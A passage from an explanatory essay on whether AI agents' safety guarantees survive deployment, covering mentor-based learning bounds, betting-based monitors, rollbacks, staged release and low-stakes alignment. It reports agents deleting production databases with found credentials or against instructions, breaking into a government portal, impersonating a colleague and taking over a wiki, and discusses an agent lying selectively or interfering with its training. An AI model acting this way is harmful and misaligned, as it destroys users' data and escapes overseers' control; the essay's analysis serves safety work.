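Dividing that expression by T gives an average regret of about T^(−1/(2n+2)). To reduce it tenfold, the agent needs 10^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 10,000 times as many in one dimension and 10²² times as many in ten. The exact bound also contains the term d log T + 1/σ, or only d log T in the version without smoothness, so even 10²² is too low. In ten dimensions without smoothness, the bound on average regret rises for about the first 3.6 billion steps before falling.

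The agent may do better than these upper bounds, but the random questions are part of the algorithm. With ten dimensions and the firm's 1,000 tasks, k is 731, so the agent asks in at least 73 percent of tasks on average. After a million tasks the figure is still 53 percent. Describing a customer database would also likely take many more than ten numbers.

The exponent reflects the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a collection of the mentor's decisions from before the start could greatly reduce that number. The firm may already have one, since people handled the past requests in its test pool. Reset trials could then fill the agent's record with cases before it enters service. There is no theorem yet for how many questions this would save.

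### Can the agent count on its mentor and its sense of distance?

Both papers measure regret against the mentor, so the guarantee would be trivial if the mentor deleted the database in the first week. Plaut and colleagues respond that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should provide a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists for an application, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." This rule is reasonable for the firm, which has a database administrator, but it is less reassuring about advanced agents because their developers may not follow it.

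The mentor's task in the method of Plaut and colleagues is easier than supervision often is, because the mentor only has to say what they would do next. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take such a sequence themselves. The agent also stays close to states the mentor would have reached, so most of its questions should concern situations the mentor knows. However, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses the rewards. The theorem guarantees that it will do nearly as well as the mentor, whereas the agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter can learn to do better. If no person can do the agent's work, there may be nobody for it to imitate. The theorem also requires the mentor to give the same answer whenever the same situation comes up, which people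 who review hundreds of merges may not do.

Plaut and colleagues defend the similarity assumption by arguing that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to intelligence. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they say, a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know only the distance to the nearest recorded case, not this description or the value of L. They also prove that without local generalization, catastrophe can be unavoidable even with a simple class of policies and smooth situations.

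With this defence, the hard part becomes getting the distance measure right. A father and son with the same name and address can look like one customer entered twice, and an agent that considers the two cases close will merge the records without asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

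The assumption behind the result about reward is stronger than the X-ray example suggests. It limits how much the probabilities of the next state can change when the agent borrows the mentor's action from a nearby state. Software usually does exactly what the agent asks, so merging two entries and leaving them alone are certain to produce different databases. The total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is then 1, the maximum. The states in which the mentor merges must therefore be at least 1/L away from those in which the mentor does not, but real duplicates range from obvious to doubtful with no such gap.

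### Is this distribution-free?

In the version with a finite Littlestone dimension, the states can follow any pattern, so the guarantee is literally distribution-free. But it excludes some very simple policies. For example, if the mentor merges entries whenever a similarity score exceeds an unknown cutoff, the class of possible policies has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The 2024 paper handles some classes of this kind separately, but the general theorem then needs smoothness, an assumption about the distribution.

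The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues also compares unfavorably with conformal prediction because it fails if the distance measure is badly chosen. A badly chosen score makes a conformal threshold less useful, but the threshold remains valid. Plaut and colleagues replace exchangeability with assumptions about the mentor and the structure of the world. This is a gain where resets are impossible, but calling the guarantee "distribution-free" would be misleading.

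Another approach avoids the distance measure but again relies on independent runs. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes guarantees it calls distribution-free for an agent that imitates an expert and then moves to an environment with different dynamics. The agent follows one of the policies that fit the expert's recorded decisions and stops as soon as a selected group of the others disagrees with it. Selecting this group requires recordings of the states the expert passes through in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there.

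The dynamics can change in any way, but the recordings must be independent runs from the new environment. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, bounding both unnecessary stops and relative regret at 10 percent takes about a million recorded runs from each environment. If a run is a year in service, the firm has no such runs. Regret is also measured only until the agent stops, so the guarantee does not cover the consequences of stopping halfway through a task.

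The firm can test some of what Plaut and colleagues assume. Before release, it can give the mentor the same reset trials as the agent and see how often the mentor does damage. After release, it can use the random questions to measure how often the agent and the mentor disagree in situations the agent considers familiar. But a situation that resembles an old one and is dangerous for a new reason may come up only once, and the agent will ask about it only if its distance measure happens to place the situation far from everything in the record.

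## Can monitoring during deployment supply the missing guarantee?

Each guarantee so far rests on an assumption that may become false after release. A firm can test such an assumption while the agent works and step in when the evidence against it is strong. An ordinary statistical test is a poor tool for this because each daily repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing by betting limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the firm checks the results.

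### Betting against an assumption

*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, a 2012 paper, describes the idea as a game. A player starts with a capital of 1, bets on a sequence of events and never risks bankruptcy. The bets must be fair, meaning that no bet increases the player's capital on average if the tested assumption is true. Mathematicians call capital that changes in this way a supermartingale, or a martingale if the average stays the same. A player who becomes rich anyway has either been lucky or found evidence against the assumption.

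Ville's inequality, from 1939, shows that if the assumption is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the player stops on reaching c, and let q be the probability that this happens. The expected final capital is then at least qc. Fair bets keep that expectation at or below 1, so q is at most 1/c. If the assumption is true, an alarm set at a capital of 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever sounding.

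Suppose the firm accepts a failure rate of 1 percent and worries about a rise to 5 percent. It multiplies the capital by 0.05/0.01 = 5 after each failed task and by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after each success. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the average factor is 1. The bets are fair as long as each task fails with probability at most 1 percent, given everything that happened before it. The tasks can otherwise depend on each other in any way.

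If the rate does rise to 5 percent, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

0.05 ln 5 + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

per task. Statisticians call the unit of this natural logarithm a nat. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 is about 6.9 nats, so the alarm takes roughly 170 tasks, or two months of the firm's work, and about eight of those tasks fail.

Bolder bets don't necessarily shorten the wait, which depends on the average growth of the logarithm of the firm's capital. The firm could stake everything on a failure at fair odds of 100 to 1. This would multiply its capital by 5 on average at the new rate, but the firm would lose everything at the first success. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example.

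### Late, small and unreported changes

The figure of 170 tasks applies if the capital is still 1 when the change comes. But while the failure rate is 1 percent, these bets lose about 0.025 nats per task, so after 500 tasks the capital is typically about four millionths. If the change comes then, the alarm takes about 470 more tasks, 23 of which fail.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that standard monitors' delays can grow in proportion to how late the change comes. To shorten the delay, they split the capital among accounts that start betting at different times. If the firm opens one of 1,000 equal accounts at each task of the year, the account that opens at the change has to grow a millionfold to trigger an alarm by itself, which takes about 335 tasks no matter when the change comes. The false-alarm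 limit is still 0.1 percent, because the total capital, including the money in unopened accounts, still isn't expected to grow unless there is a change. When independent data switch once from one distribution to another, their method's delay grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change, which they prove is the best possible rate. In one simulation, their method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than the standard method.

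A firm can also accept occasional false alarms, for example one per 10,000 tasks on average. The monitor will then usually detect changes faster, but it will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes.

Small changes take far longer to detect. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, even a bettor who knows the new rate needs about 6,300 tasks, more than six years of the firm's work. Unreported failures also delay detection. If the firm notices only half of its failures, the rise to 5 percent looks like a rise to 2.5 percent. At that rate the bets described above have almost no tendency to grow, so there will probably be no alarm within a year.

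### When eight failures are too many

When the mistakes are wrong phone numbers, a delay of 170 tasks does little harm. The firm can correct eight wrong numbers, whereas without a monitor it would have had about 50 in a year.

If deleted records have no backup, this alarm comes too late to prevent the loss. It cannot sound before the fifth failure, because four failures multiply the starting capital by at most 625. The firm could test a much stricter limit, such as 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, so that a single failure is strong evidence. If it stakes a thousandth of its starting capital on a failure in each of 1,000 tasks, the first failure returns 100 times the starting capital. An alarm set at that level would sound immediately after the first failure, but that failure would already have deleted a record.

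A monitor can respond before the first failure only if something measurable comes before that failure, and even then the warning may be too late. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which studies monitors for robots, counts an alarm as early if it comes before the shortest successful run of the task would have ended. By that definition, an early alarm may still come after the failure has become unrecoverable. The capped policies of Prinster and colleagues, by contrast, limit the risk before the agent acts.

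### Testing exchangeability as scores arrive

If the firm has no particular failure rate in mind and only wants to know whether live tasks still resemble the trials, it can use a conformal test martingale, which bets on the ranks of the scores. For each new task, the monitor computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bet that pays 1.5 − p is then fair because its average payoff is 1, but it makes money if unusually high scores keep arriving. The bettor must use only the p-values because, according to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a martingale based on the full data would have to stay constant under exchangeability and could never detect anything.

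Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, simulated 10,000 yes-or-no results in which the rate of "yes" rose from 10 to 40 percent halfway through. A bettor who knew neither rate reached a capital of about 10¹⁹⁵. But the evidence cannot keep growing exponentially, because each new score joins the comparison group and the higher rate gradually becomes "the new normal".

This matters much more for a firm with less data. Suppose the comparison group is the firm's 1,000 trials, which had a failure rate of 1 percent, and the rate in service is 5 percent. By the same kind of calculation, the best possible bettor typically needs about 240 tasks to reach 1,000 to 1. If the comparison group is only 100 tasks from before the change, the evidence typically levels off at about 12 to 1, and the alarm will probably never sound. If the rate was 5 percent from the beginning, the results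 may be exchangeable, in which case there is no change to detect.

MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests*, a guide to a software library for conformal prediction, points out that no single test is good at finding every violation of exchangeability. The guide also describes risk monitoring, which instead checks whether the error rate has risen above an agreed limit. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for this approach because many changes in the data are harmless, and alarms about them waste people's time.

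### Changes that need no alarm

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to adapt to harmless changes and sound an alarm only for the rest. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. The model can adjust if more young adults arrive, because it already has plenty of data about them, but not if patients are much older than any it was trained on or if a new microbe makes the infection more severe in children.

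WATCH runs two monitors. One tests only whether the inputs, such as the patients' ages, have changed. When this monitor detects a change, the main monitor starts reweighting the calibration cases by estimated likelihood ratios, as in weighted conformal prediction. If reweighting accounts for the new data, the main monitor raises no alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm after a change in the inputs, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to correct. If it raises an alarm without such a change, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

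In a test on US medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time, so no alarm was needed. The standard martingale raised one anyway, but WATCH did not. On images with increasing brightness errors, WATCH raised no alarm at the milder levels but did at the most severe.

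They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the false-alarm probability limited to 1 percent. On three datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, while a method that tracks the error rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803. The standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the advantage of reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms. Even 116 cases would be more than a month of the firm's work.

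Prinster and colleagues found, with help from the language model Claude Opus 5, that their original theorem was false without a further assumption, which they call bag sufficiency. Under this assumption, the next case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. They note that their practical method and experiments are unaffected, because independent cases satisfy the assumption automatically. An agent's tasks in a continuing world often don't satisfy it. For example, correcting an address and then merging two entries can leave a different database from merging them first, and the next task starts from that database. The experiments also used fixed datasets that the model could not influence, and Prinster and colleagues leave the monitoring of AI agents to future work.

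### Alarms in 135 runs out of 135

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested what happens when a conformal monitor controls a system that learns as it runs. Three pretrained models made forecasts for five public data series, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A correction layer adjusted the forecasts and kept learning from its own errors, which the monitor also used. The monitor raised an alarm when the evidence against exchangeability reached 20 to 1, so no more than about 5 percent of runs on exchangeable data should ever have triggered one.

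Han and Qu ran three versions of the system on every combination of model and series, with three random seeds each and no errors added to the data. If the scores had been exchangeable, Ville's inequality implies that at most about seven of the 135 runs would be expected to have a false alarm. All 135 had at least one alarm, and the number per run ranged from 18 to 1,340. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. But when they ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, all 60 runs had alarms, so the system's own learning was enough to break exchangeability.

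These results do not contradict Ville's inequality. The scores were not exchangeable, so the alarms were correct as a test of that assumption, but they were useless as a sign that something had gone wrong.

The alarms also made the forecasts worse. In the full version, each alarm made the correction layer adapt faster for 50 steps and reset the layer's estimate of its own uncertainty. During a difficult period in the weather series, alarms came every five to ten steps and kept the system adapting at nearly its fastest rate. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the errors grew out of control in all six runs. Han and Qu traced this mainly to the reset of the uncertainty estimate, together with a test setup that revealed outcomes earlier than a real deployment would. When outcomes arrived with a realistic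 delay, none of the nine weather runs went out of control, but their errors were still higher than without the monitor.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Premise Is the Problem* that overlapping data alone can cause such alarms. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true outcomes. In a simulation with fresh random errors for every forecast, 2 or 3 of 60 runs had an alarm. When consecutive forecasts shared their errors, as in the real system, 58 or 59 did. An office agent can produce similar overlap. If one wrong merge spoils five tasks in a row and the firm counts five failures, the capital in the earlier example passes 1,000 because of a single mistake.

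Learning can also hide a real change from a monitor. After a lasting change in the data, a monitor that used the errors of the unadapted model sounded an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same monitor never did so when it used the errors of the adapted system, which had already adjusted to the change. If a firm's agent learns from its notes, the monitor could therefore fail to sound an alarm even when the firm's customers or database have changed considerably.

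### Testing a model of the world instead

Testing exchangeability is of little use when it is already known to be false. Kurečka and colleagues instead test a model of the environment that gives a range of probabilities for what happens next, given any history. The first example above used such a model, with a range of 0 to 1 percent for failure. The environment may have memory and change over time, as long as its probabilities stay within the model's ranges. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm without requiring resets or exchangeability.

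Kurečka and colleagues illustrate the choice of bets with an agent that walks along a line of 13 cells. According to the model, a step goes in the intended direction with a probability of 65 to 85 percent. In reality, a wind raises this to 95 percent for steps to the right and lowers it to 55 percent for steps to the left. For an agent that mostly tries to go left, a monitor that knew about the wind would need about 130 steps to detect that the model was wrong. A monitor that learned separate probabilities for each cell took about 2,100 steps, and one that used the agent's position to pool evidence across cells took about 350. A fourth monitor used only the probability the model gave each outcome. It cannot detect the wind if the agent tries both directions equally often, because the errors in the model then cancel out.

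All these monitors have the same limit on false alarms. How quickly they detect a change, if at all, depends on how well their bets fit it, and no distribution-free theorem can guarantee a good fit to an unknown change. Whether detection prevents any harm depends on how much damage has already occurred and how the firm responds.

### After silence and after an alarm

A quiet monitor is not evidence that the tested assumption is true. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the bettor loses capital when the data are exchangeable, but a bettor who bets on the wrong kind of change also loses capital. No monitor can detect a danger that has not yet affected the data, such as the full archive disk in the earlier example. The firm can measure part of a monitor's power by planting known faults in copies of its data and recording how long each alarm takes, though this covers only faults someone has thought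 of.

The firm's response to an alarm changes the data that follow. If the firm has a person approve every merge, failures may fall back to 1 percent because of the approvals, and the monitor can no longer show whether the agent itself has improved. If the firm restores an old copy of the database, later tasks start from yet another state. Either way, the old comparison group no longer fits, and the firm has no scores yet from the new arrangement. The firm can restart the monitor with a capital of 1, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000 and ten monitoring periods in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is at most 1 percent, provided the assumption being tested holds again in each period.

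## Can deployment be made more like a series of resets?

A firm that restores an old copy of its database after an alarm performs a crude reset during deployment. Engineers also have finer tools, such as saving copies of the system, holding back an agent's actions until somebody approves them, clearing the agent's memory between tasks, and limiting what each task can access or change. None of these tools restores the whole world, but each reduces at least one of the four differences described at the start: state carries over, the agent influences its own data, some changes are permanent, and there is only one history.

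### Going back to a saved copy

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, and a rollback returns the system to that state. A rollback has to restore the customer-records agent's notes along with the database. Otherwise the agent might rely on notes about merges that no longer exist. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes snapshots for a software-building agent that include the project's files, the agent's conversation and any connected databases. According to Neon, which supplies the databases, a user who previews an old snapshot gets a separate branch of the database from that moment, and the agent's memory returns to the same date.

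A rollback removes carry-over inside the copied system and can reverse a deletion that would otherwise be permanent, but it can't undo a wrong letter that a customer has already received. It also removes good work along with bad. If the firm finds in week 30 that a merge in week 2 was wrong, restoring the week 2 copy would discard the work from about 560 later tasks. That copy may no longer exist, since Replit's *Data recovery* lists only seven days of history for live databases on one of its plans. A rollback also brings back entries that the firm deleted on purpose, for example at a customer's request. In their survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life of an agent's stored state.

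Branches can also restore part of the original guarantee. In the thirtieth week, for example, the firm can copy its current database and the agent's notes and run reset trials from the copy. If the next live request comes from the same mix as the trial requests, the next live task is exchangeable with the trials, and a conformal threshold is valid for it. But that task then changes the database, so the exact guarantee covers only that task, and the next one needs new trials. Someone also has to work out the correct result of each trial for the current database, and simulated customers have to receive any emails the agent sends during the trials. The firm might repeat the trials once a month instead, but it would then have to assume that little changes in between.

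### Holding actions back

With staged release, an agent's actions change a draft, which takes effect only when somebody approves it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how this works at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. Users see a list of all proposed changes and can discard any of them before the rest take effect. Railway also delays deletions by 48 hours, during which the user can undo them.

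Staging mainly deals with permanent changes. It works even for messages, because the firm can still delete an email that is waiting in the outbox. But somebody has to recognize the mistake in time. A 48-hour delay does not help if customers' complaints take ten weeks to arrive, and a reviewer who approves everything does not help either.

Waiting for approval creates another problem. If 30 merges are pending, the next task can start from a database without them, which is out of date, or from a draft that includes them, even though the reviewer may still reject some. In the second case, rejecting one merge can invalidate several tasks that built on it.

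### Less memory and fewer permissions

Clearing the agent's memory before each task prevents its earlier notes, such as a wrong rule recorded in March, from affecting later tasks. It also stops the agent from learning from its own past, which was one way the agent influenced its data. However, all changes to the database remain, and the agent loses the knowledge that helped all 20 models in the workplace experiments by Huang and colleagues.

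Narrow permissions limit the damage that one task can do. In July 2025, Replit's agent wiped the live data of a customer, Jason Lemkin, despite clear instructions. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company then separated the live database from a development copy for all new apps. Replit's *Production databases* states that the agent can edit only the development copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When the user publishes the app, changes to the copy's structure also apply to the live database, so a table that the agent deleted from the copy disappears from the live version too.

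| Measure | Carry-over | Influence on its own data | Permanent changes | One history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and rollback | Removes it inside the copied system | Leaves people's reactions in place | Reverses those inside the copied system | Allows new trials from the current state |
| Staged release | Stops rejected changes | Prevents reactions to rejected actions | Prevents those a reviewer catches in time | No effect |
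| Fresh memory | Removes it from the agent's notes only | Stops the agent learning from its past | No effect | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Confines it to what the agent can touch | Reduces it | Prevents forbidden actions, if no other route exists | No effect |

None of these measures gives the firm a second independent year. Trials from a branch provide many samples of the next task but only one sample of the 29 weeks that led up to it.

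### Agents that learn to go back

An agent can also learn to restore the starting state through its own actions. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trained simulated robots with two policies. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, returns the robot to the start. The reset policy learns to estimate how well a return would go after each possible action. If the estimate for a proposed action is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the robot acts.

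In a small grid with squares that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. A robot that pushed a puck eventually did as well as with ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck.

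If a reset policy always restored the exact starting distribution, the attempts of a fixed task policy would be exchangeable again. A learned reset only approximates this, and its estimates can be wrong early in training, when the robot may still enter a position it cannot leave. Getting stuck is acceptable in a laboratory where a person can free the robot, but a learned reset offers little protection against a first disaster.

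### Requests that may or may not have succeeded

Office software has a similar idea called compensation, in which a later action repairs an earlier one, for example by cancelling a wrong invoice. The agent has to know what happened in order to compensate correctly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, study cases in which the agent doesn't know what happened.

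Suppose the firm's agent asks a billing service to send an invoice and receives no reply. The request may have failed or succeeded, or it may still be on its way. If the agent repeats it, the customer may get two invoices. This can happen even if the agent first checks that no invoice exists, because the original request may still go through a minute later. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize and ignore a repeated request, but these keys can expire.

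Zhu and colleagues' software keeps a set B of all states that fit what it has observed so far. After action a and observation o, the new set is

B′ = { f(s, a) : s is in B and obs(s, a) = o },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows and obs(s, a) is what the agent would then observe. The software blocks any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate invoice, in even one of these states, however improbable that state is. A planner then recommends one of the remaining options, such as checking again, waiting, repeating the request, compensating or asking a person.

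In 58 matched pairs of simulated runs, language models finished their task in a way the software could confirm as safe 30 times with the planner's advice and 9 times without it. The same safety check applied to both groups, so the advice helped the models finish their work rather than avoid harm. The planning itself may not be essential, because in a separate test without language models, the planner and three other methods each completed 28 of 37 cases.

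The method requires a firm to supply a complete list of how each service its agent uses might behave, including how long a request can take. The safety check is only as reliable as this list. Even with a complete list, some effects have no compensation. Zhu and colleagues note that deleting a record cannot retract a message that somebody has already received.

### Errors that a restored agent repeats

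A rollback also has to restore a state from before the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were trying to answer difficult questions. Errors typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run and typically stayed hidden for another 67 percent of it. In a 100-step run that followed this pattern, an operator who saw the failure at step 85 and went back ten steps would restore a state that already contained the error.

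Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would follow again. Better use of available evidence might have helped more often. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it.

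In one of their examples, the agent also changed something outside itself. It needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Rolling back the agent's memory would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

A language model, Claude, annotated the runs and marked only 38 of its 96 records as high confidence. Human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs provide a partial check. In 37 of those runs, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the labeled mistake. The study includes only failures, so it does not show how often agents recover without help. The figure of 35 out of 95 is best read as a rough sign that saving the agent's memory is not enough.

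### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take actions that can't be undone. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and classified it. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

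Even at this low rate, the firm's agent would take 160 irreversible actions in a year of 1,000 tasks if it makes 20 tool calls per task. Most of them may be harmless, since a correct email is just as irreversible as a wrong one. The figure therefore measures how often a rollback would be incomplete, not how often agents cause damage.

The sample gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where file changes are often easy to reverse. The rate could be higher for an agent that mostly writes to customers. The researchers also could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, and they could not separate real work from tests. The sample covers only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

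Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, which can miss damage that takes two steps. For example, a firm can recover if an agent deletes either a database or its backup, because it can copy the one that remains, but not if the agent deletes both.

Human oversight may prevent some of these errors. Eighty percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73 percent is probably an overestimate.

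### A database gone in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane), written before the data was restored. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume hosted by Railway in nine seconds.

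Versions of three of the measures above existed, but none of them stopped the agent. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions in the live system. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice clear. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. The backups seemed to have disappeared with the data. The agent's instructions also prohibited running destructive commands without a request, but a written instruction cannot block a command.

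PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. The payment system kept charging new clients who were missing from the restored database. By Monday, Railway had recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

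The restore brought back the records, but it could not undo Saturday's work at the rental counters or give back the hours people had spent rebuilding bookings from emails and payment histories. If a firm keeps working from an old copy while somebody recovers the newer one, it also has to merge the two afterwards.

Recovery is not always complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. In the same month, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collected reports of similar deletions from several developers.

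### A portal breached 83 days earlier

Backups help even less when an agent takes information instead of deleting it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian parliamentary documents to reconstruct a breach on June 19, 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

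Restoring the server could have removed the test file, but nothing done to the server could take back what the agent had already read. The deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026), and the government later published it. If the agent had read patient records, the loss of secrecy would have been permanent and far more serious.

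The delay would have made a rollback difficult in any case. OpenAI documented the breach in August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, and informed the government agency on September 10. That was 83 days after the breach according to the documents, though the prime minister dated the breach to July 18. The government closed the portal, moved its data and ordered an inquiry, and the case strengthened its plans for an AI safety law. Later agents will work in a world changed by these reactions, which no technical measure can reset.

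### When no small number of mistakes matters

A firm can try to ensure that no single mistake matters much, instead of trying to reverse every one. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, only the average over many decisions matters, so developers can let an agent make mistakes and train it on the results.

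The blog post *low vs high stakes alignment* states the condition more formally. Developers keep retraining the agent, but with a delay of perhaps one to three months. A bound c limits how much harm one action can do, even if the agent acts well afterward. That harm includes every later consequence of the action, so deleting a database counts for all the damage that follows, even if the agent performs well for the rest of the year.

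Suppose the firm's agent starts making a new kind of mistake, and correcting it takes ten weeks, during which the agent performs 200 tasks. If each task involves one decision, the total harm is at most 200c, where c is the most harm one decision can cause. If c is 50 euros, the bound is 10,000 euros, which the firm may accept. If a single deletion can cost five million euros, the bound is a billion euros, which is too high to be useful. The measures described above can make a deployment low-stakes by reducing c.

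*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this condition in an argument about much more capable agents. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges the exchange.

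The argument consists of four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest after release, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. Continued training supports the third claim because the developers keep correcting the agent as its work changes, so they don't have to assume, as a tester with reset episodes does, that new tasks resemble old ones. The fourth claim, the low-stakes condition, is necessary because a mostly honest agent may still tell some lies.

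The argument fails if the lies are concentrated in the decisions that matter most. Suppose the agent answers one question in 1,000 falsely. If these answers are spread at random over routine experiments, repeating the experiments will expose many of them. But if the agent lies only when somebody asks whether the next model is safe to release, it is just as honest on average, but the result could be a disaster.

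Copies of the agent that share a fault can also all fail on the same day, long before any retraining. Continued training corrects errors only if the judge recognizes them, so it will not correct a false result that convinces everyone. If the agent can interfere with its own training, the delay has no limit, and the bound of 200c in the example no longer holds. The sketch presents several of its steps as open research problems.

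A firm can check the low-stakes condition better than many of the assumptions in earlier theorems. Engineers can give the agent's access token to a test program and try every destructive command on a copy of the system. PocketOS might have learned this way that its token could delete a volume. But the check covers only the tokens and routes that the engineers know about, and the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

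### Fresh sessions in a shared world

Clearing each agent's memory does not separate agents that can write to the same place. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran their own message board there. If the posts came from many separate runs, as their number suggests, the wiki served as a shared memory that clearing each agent's own notes would not have erased.

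The owners of a public wiki can restore its old pages, but only after they learn that something is wrong. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events.

The same problem can occur inside one firm. Suppose the customer-records firm runs 50 short sessions a day, each with an empty memory. If the third session merges two customers by mistake, the remaining 47 start from a database that contains the error. The agents in those sessions have no notes about the merge and may treat the combined entry as correct. The sessions' results are then not independent, even though every agent started with an empty memory.

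Rolling the database back to the moment before the third session would also undo the work of the 47 sessions after it. To remove only the bad merge, the firm needs a record of which session made each change and which later changes relied on it. It could instead give each session its own copy of the database, but it would have to combine 50 copies at the end of the day, and two sessions may have changed the same customer's data in different ways.
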